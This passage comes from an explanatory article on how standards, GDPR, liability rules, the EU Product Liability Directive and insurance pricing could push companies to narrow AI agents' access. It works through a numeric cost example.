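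Voluntary standards can become binding if a customer writes them into a contract or a regulator adopts them. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST planned to hear from the financial, health care and education sectors. A bank regulator could require every bank it supervises to follow such standards, which would remove the advantage a bank gets from ignoring them while others comply.

### Data protection, liability and insurance

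Data protection law already binds many organisations that use agents. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, and regulators can fine those that do not. A company whose agent could read every customer's file for no good reason would have trouble defending that choice after a leak, even though the GDPR does not mention shell access or mail tokens. A regulator's warning about agents makes it harder for a company to claim that the risk was unforeseeable, though it creates no new duty by itself. The GDPR does not cover purely personal activity, so it puts little pressure on someone who runs OpenClaw at home.

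Liability could make companies pay for harm to others. In the original example, the company is left with 6 under broad access and 5 under narrow access. Narrow access would become the better choice if the company had to pay more than about 14% of the losses it caused to outsiders. Broad access would become worse than having no agent only if the company had to pay more than 75%. With these numbers, modest liability would be enough to make the company narrow the agent's access, but not to make it stop using one.

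Even 14% may be hard to reach, because victims have to discover the harm and prove who caused it. If one victim in ten did both and received full compensation, the company would pay only 10%. The joint guidance warns that when several agents work on a task, scattered logs and unclear decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. It recommends that organisations define legal accountability in their own policies, but an internal policy does not give an injured customer a right to compensation.

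The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for the destruction of their private data, but not for a breach of privacy alone. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not cover OpenClaw.

Insurance affects only the companies that buy it, and its effect depends on how it is priced. If an insurer covered the company's own losses for a flat premium of 4, broad access would leave the company with 6 and narrow access with only 3, so the company would have less reason to be careful than before. If the company were fully liable for harm to others and the insurer covered that too, a fair premium would be 12 for broad access and 3 for narrow. Broad access would then leave the company with −2 and narrow access with 4. To set such premiums,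 an insurer would have to know what each agent can reach and how often agents cause losses, but there are few confirmed losses, and many companies lack a complete list of their own agents.
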